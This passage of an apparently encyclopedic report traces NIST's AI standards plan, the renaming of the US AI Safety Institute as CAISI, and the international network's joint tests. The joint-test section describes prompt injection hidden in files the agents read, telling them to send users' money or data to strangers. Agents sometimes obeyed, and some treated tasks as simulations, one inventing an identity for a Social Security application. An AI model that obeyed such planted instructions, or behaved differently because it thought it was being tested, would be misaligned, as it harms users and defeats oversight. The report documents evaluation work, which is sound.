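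The second tier covers topics that need more scientific work before standards can be written. These include measuring the energy that AI models use, agreeing on datasets for tests, and checking whether a product meets a standard, which requires the standard to exist. The third tier covers topics that need much more basic research, such as explaining why a system made a decision, arranging how people and AI work together, and comparing the performance of different AI chips.

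Companies may ignore a standard written before researchers understand the problem, or a government may make a useless one mandatory. But if a standards committee waits too long, large companies will already have built their products around their own methods. As a compromise, NIST published guidelines and technical reports first, since these take less time and bind people less.

### Other countries, civil society and human rights

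People NIST consulted said that most participants in AI standards bodies come from industry, especially large technology companies. Start-ups often lack the staff to take part. Civil society groups and academics find the procedures opaque or don't see how the work relates to their goals. Low- and middle-income countries were largely missing, although they may be more exposed to some of AI's risks, such as job losses and cybercrime.

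NIST proposed translating important documents, looking for ways to widen access to paywalled standards, and training newcomers. It suggested recruiting researchers at AI conferences with a standards "roadshow" and building a worldwide network of scientific experts. The State Department, USAID and other agencies were to use foreign aid and diplomatic programs to help people in partner countries take part, and NIST was to consult American civil society on its priorities. These measures address the reasons people gave for staying away, but a small charity that learns how a committee works would still have to pay someone to attend it for years. The plan has no budget and no target for the number of new participants.

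Because countries differ on whose values the standards should reflect, NIST also suggested that standards writers could look for common ground in existing international agreements, including human rights treaties. It noted that many governments have joined these treaties and that many companies have endorsed the UN Guiding Principles. It also cited two standards bodies that had already included human rights in their work, IEEE (an engineers' association) in its principles for autonomous systems and ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) in its guidance on social responsibility.

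This passage closely resembles the argument of Latonero's 2018 report, but the State Department and many outside groups made the same case, so the resemblance doesn't show that he wrote it. The passage is also weaker than his report, in which he argued that AI should at least respect human rights. NIST wrote only that human rights agreements can be a "starting point" for finding consensus and that participants can reflect their existing commitments, so a committee is free to do neither.

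The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, has since criticized AI standards that defer to local law on rights protections instead of using international norms. In *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit*, it also criticized standards that cover only a few rights or that replace human rights language with words such as "ethics" and "trust".

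NIST accepted public comments on the draft from April 29 to June 2, 2024. Companies and trade groups account for more than half of the submissions on NIST's list, so the consultation had some of the imbalance NIST wanted to correct in standards bodies. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates the private US standards system, approved of the open, consensus-based process. ANSI (2024) urged the government to keep prioritizing standards that work across industries, and supported helping poorer countries take part. It also gave examples of groups writing standards for particular industries, and the July version has a section on such work.

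TechNet (2024), a technology trade group, put more weight on American leadership, arguing that AI will be safe everywhere only if the US leads the world in AI investment, research, development and deployment. It also supported talks with "allied and competing nations". EPIC (2024), a privacy organization, sent recommendations on how NIST should engage stakeholders.

### The 2025 edition

NIST issued a new edition on April 29, 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order, and described the changes as "minor editorial updates". The catalogue lists Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) as authors, omitting Tabassi and giving Roberts's first name as Kathleen instead of Kamie.

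NIST almost entirely replaced the abstract in the 2025 edition. The 2024 abstract was mainly about the executive order. It quoted Biden's instructions, stated that the plan fulfilled them, and said a further document would cover what agencies would do over the next 180 days. The 2025 abstract mentions neither the order nor the further document. It consists mostly of a paragraph from the 2024 edition about how the government had prepared the plan, and NIST cut parts of that paragraph.

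The 2024 paragraph opened by citing section 11(b) of Executive Order 14110 as the reason for the plan, which NIST removed. NIST kept the mention of a December 2023 request for information "on selected tasks related to EO 14110" but dropped the reference to the order. It also cut the mention of a discussion of the draft with the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations that worked with the institute Latonero had joined in 2024.

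The later version repeats word for word the sentence about listening sessions with foreign governments, businesses, academics and civil society, and the acknowledgment of USAID, which the administration was by then dismantling. The keywords are identical in both years and include "diverse multistakeholder engagement". The catalogue therefore shows no sign of a retreat on inclusion. Neither abstract mentions human rights, so they don't show whether the passage on treaties or the list of human rights commitments changed.

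The loss of the executive order was not a minor change, though "minor" fairly describes the surviving account of the consultation. The 2024 plan carried out a presidential instruction, and agencies had a deadline for reporting their progress. The 2025 abstract cites no order behind the plan and sets no date for any further step. NIST had little choice about dropping the order, which no longer existed, but it could have set a new reporting deadline. The loss of USAID also matters more than any edit, because the plan had relied on the agency to help bring poorer countries into standards work.

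NIST's AI Resource Center still listed the 2025 edition of the plan in September 2026. The AI Risk Management Framework faces more explicit changes. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The last item affects the part of the govern function that recommends a diverse workforce for managing AI risks. The instruction does not mention civil liberties or human rights. NIST is still working on the revision.

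The agency's stated aims for standards have changed too. In 2024 NIST wanted American leadership, but it also wrote that standards should not favor particular nations, because other countries would be slow to adopt ones that did. By March 2026, one of its stated goals for its AI work was to "position the U.S. to dominate" in AI technical standards (NIST, 2026).

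## The US AI Safety Institute and the international network, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Latonero Head of International Engagement at the US AI Safety Institute. NIST had set up the institute at President Biden's direction to research AI safety, test advanced models and write guidance. Government Technology reported that Raimondo called it "not a regulator" and compared it to a government science lab. The institute tested companies' models with the companies' agreement.

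The U.S. Department of Commerce said Latonero would lead the institute's work with other countries toward "globally aligned approaches to guidance, testing, and standards development". He would also build partnerships with similar government institutes, international organizations and standards bodies, with the goal of forming a global scientific network for AI safety. Raimondo chose Rob Reich, a political scientist on leave from Stanford, to work with civil society. The department also credited Latonero with helping to lead international AI policy at the White House, "including on the AI executive order". It did not specify what he contributed to the 2023 order, but he probably worked on its international side.

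### From Seoul to San Francisco

Raimondo launched the network a month later, at the AI Seoul Summit. Governments promised in its founding document, the Seoul Statement, to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety" and to make their institutes' work compatible. They set no specific goals. They suggested only that the institutes might coordinate research, share information and develop tests together, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the network's first members, and Kenya joined instead.

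CSIS gave practical reasons for the United States to take part in the network. Shared definitions of safety could make trade easier, as shared technical standards do. The network also included the EU's AI Office, which was about to write a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. Nearly all of those developers were American, so the US government wanted to take part in discussions with the office.

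The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. NIST's fact sheet on the meeting (2024) lists the ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the US institute as first chair. The members agreed to work together on safety research, good practice for testing models, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and including more countries and sharing information.

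Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (images, audio and text made by AI), which people can use for fraud, impersonation or child sexual abuse material. The total includes only one year of Australian and South Korean funding, though South Korea planned to spend $7.2 million over four years. USAID planned to provide $3.8 million, about a third of the total, and to use that money for wider work in poorer countries as well.

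Members agreed that assessments of AI risk should be, among other things, "multistakeholder" and "iterative". Latonero and Agarwal had called for similar qualities in human rights impact assessments in 2021, but these words are common in AI policy, so the similarity is not evidence of who wrote the statement.

In San Francisco, Raimondo warned against advancing AI as fast as possible "without thinking of the consequences", TIME reported. Hong Yuen Poon, a Singaporean official, took safety seriously but was also concerned about the "missed use" of AI, a common worry among developing countries, according to Axios' *AI's global safety dance* (2024). The US institute, meanwhile, announced it would lead a task force with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to test models for national security risks.

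### How a joint test works

The Network's most concrete work has been its joint tests, in which several institutes divide up a single evaluation and compare results. In the first one, completed before the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They measured its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it added claims that were not in a text it had been given. Small differences in method could change the results, which is a serious problem if one government relies on another's tests.

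*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second test, in which nine members examined whether models' safeguards held up across languages. The third test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan, use software tools and carry out tasks. It mainly aimed to improve testing methods rather than to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

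Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The testers simulated all the software tools, so no real money moved when an agent made a transfer.

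In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as another person's chat history, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did not obey it. The remaining tasks were harmless requests with a risk in the details, such as a request to post some tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password.

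Human annotators then read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and marked it pass or fail. Two other language models graded the same records so the institutes could see how well AI judges agree with people.

The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. In the second joint test, which used ordinary conversation, some pass rates had reached about 99 percent, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. The pass rate also measures more than safety, since an agent failed if it refused a harmless request and could fail because it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

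A model could also seem safe because it was incompetent. When the user's request was harmless, both models did better in Farsi than in English, even with a hidden malicious instruction in the file. The Canadian team that analyzed the Farsi results suspected that the models were worse at following the attacker's Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. This is probably the most useful finding of the exercise, because someone who saw only the pass rates would conclude that the models were safer in Farsi.

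At least seven times in English, an agent's output suggested that it was treating the task as a simulation. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number, then added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". A test like that can't show what the agent would do with a real application form.

The AI judges disagreed with the human annotators in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Translation also caused errors. If someone translated a name in a task but not in the matching software tool, the tool could fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. The institutes ran each model only once per language,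 and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

The UK led the cybersecurity strand. British, Australian and EU testers gave two other models "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent solves a hacking puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. They took 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench collection and 79 from the Intercode collection, and had each model try every task ten times. Then they changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score.

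The choice of task collection affected the results most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output lowered one model's scores, but Seah and colleagues name one model in their summary and another in their analysis. About half of the Intercode tasks ended in success on some attempts and failure on others, so a single attempt can easily give a misleading result. The testers found signs of faults in the test computers, such as missing files, in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do.

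The models are now well over a year old, and these lessons about method remain more useful than the scores. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues noted in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that the United States did not take part in the third test. However, the testers ran Cybench with code from the US institute.

### The renaming of the institute and the Network

Before the third test came out, the US institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025. Lutnick complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). According to SSTI's summary of the announcement, CAISI was to be industry's main contact in the government, help companies develop voluntary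 standards, and make voluntary agreements with AI developers. Abroad, it was to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and ensure "US dominance of international AI standards".

CAISI stayed inside NIST and continued to evaluate models, so much of the work carried over. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao also found Lutnick's reasoning somewhat contradictory, because CAISI was to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

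The sharpest criticism came from Data & Society, where Latonero had once led the human rights work. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argued that the government was pushing academics and civil society aside in favor of industry, and that research on bias and discrimination would suffer although these are among AI's best-documented harms. But the problem predated the institute's new name. Oduro reports that in November 2023 NIST proposed a working group on society and technology for the institute's consortium, which later became a group on safety and security. The UK had also renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025 and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

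In July 2025, about six weeks after the US institute became CAISI, the Network's directors met in Vancouver during a machine learning conference. The United States attended, so Oduro went too far in also writing that the government's interest in working with other countries on AI safety was over. In a photo caption, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources named Latonero among the Network's representatives. The Vancouver meeting is his latest known appearance in the role. No public remarks he made while in the post are known, and neither is any later position.

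The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*) that the members agreed in Vancouver to keep working together even though their governments' policies were diverging. After the American and British changes, the members also discussed renaming the Network, but some objected.

The objections did not last, and in December 2025, at a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and argued that public trust helps people adopt the technology. It did not say specifically why the new name omits "safety".

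In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI stated its own aims more directly, saying it wanted technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Network may have survived the change of administration because reliable tests are equally useful to a government worried about foreign rivals and one worried about fraud.

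### Guidance for evaluators

In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, including that evaluators should state a test's purpose, make it repeatable and report how uncertain the results are. They also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they left harder questions open, including whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, and how much evaluators should publish when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

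The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with more detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), on July 24, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance is for outside organizations that test models on behalf of businesses and governments. Much of it covers "elicitation", which means adjusting the prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. An evaluator who keeps adjusting them on the same questions will get a score that is too high, so the guidance recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use four for a first look and about 150 for adjusting the prompts, then calculate the reported score from the remaining 46.

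The members also advised evaluators to check AI judges against human judgments on a representative sample. The third joint test illustrates the need for this check. The members recommended keeping full records, checking whether models find the answers online, and reporting any output in which a model mentions being tested.

The guidance covers existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who followed all of it could accurately measure how well a model answers chemistry questions and still not know whether the model is safe to release. The Network plans more guidance, particularly on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*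 (2026).

### Civil society and social science

In September 2024, two months before the San Francisco meeting, staff and leaders of the US institute heard from academics and campaigners at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Fifteen organizations took part, including Data & Society, the Mozilla Foundation and the Equiano Institute in South Africa. One participant argued that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, and is not a property of the model itself. If so, testers have to study the places where people use the model, and need anthropologists, linguists and other social scientists as well as engineers. Latonero had mentioned this sociotechnical approach when he took the White House job. The participants also wanted civil society to help map the harms of AI, possibly with incentives for contributing, according to the Institute for Advanced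 Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) proposed separate talks alongside the Network's technical meetings. The talks would be loosely modeled on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear risks during the Cold War.

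There is a case for keeping the group small. CSIS warned that international collaboration takes up the time of the few government staff who know the subject. Participants at the listening session also doubted that countries with very different approaches could agree in standards bodies on questions such as how much risk is acceptable.

The Network's members accepted part of the case for including others. They invited civil society leaders to San Francisco, and their research agenda on synthetic content called for social science as well as technical work. The British and American accounts of the San Diego meeting mention industry, academics and technical organizations but not civil society. Civil society organizations attended the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. That month, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argued that evaluators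 should test applications as well as models, because people use whole applications rather than bare models. A similar point had come up at the listening session.

Social science is less evident in CAISI's recruitment. In a December 2025 call for CAISI staff, NIST (2025) listed engineers, computational biologists, experts in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and researchers who measure AI systems in real settings. It invited "other talent" to apply but did not mention social scientists.

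Member governments can also take part in the tests without controlling them. In the second joint test, Kenyan staff labeled and analyzed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten fraud tasks and the accompanying tools, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the three tests. They found none for Canada either, so a lack of money is not the whole explanation, and the records don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. The third test included Hindi and Telugu, although India is not a member of the network. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.
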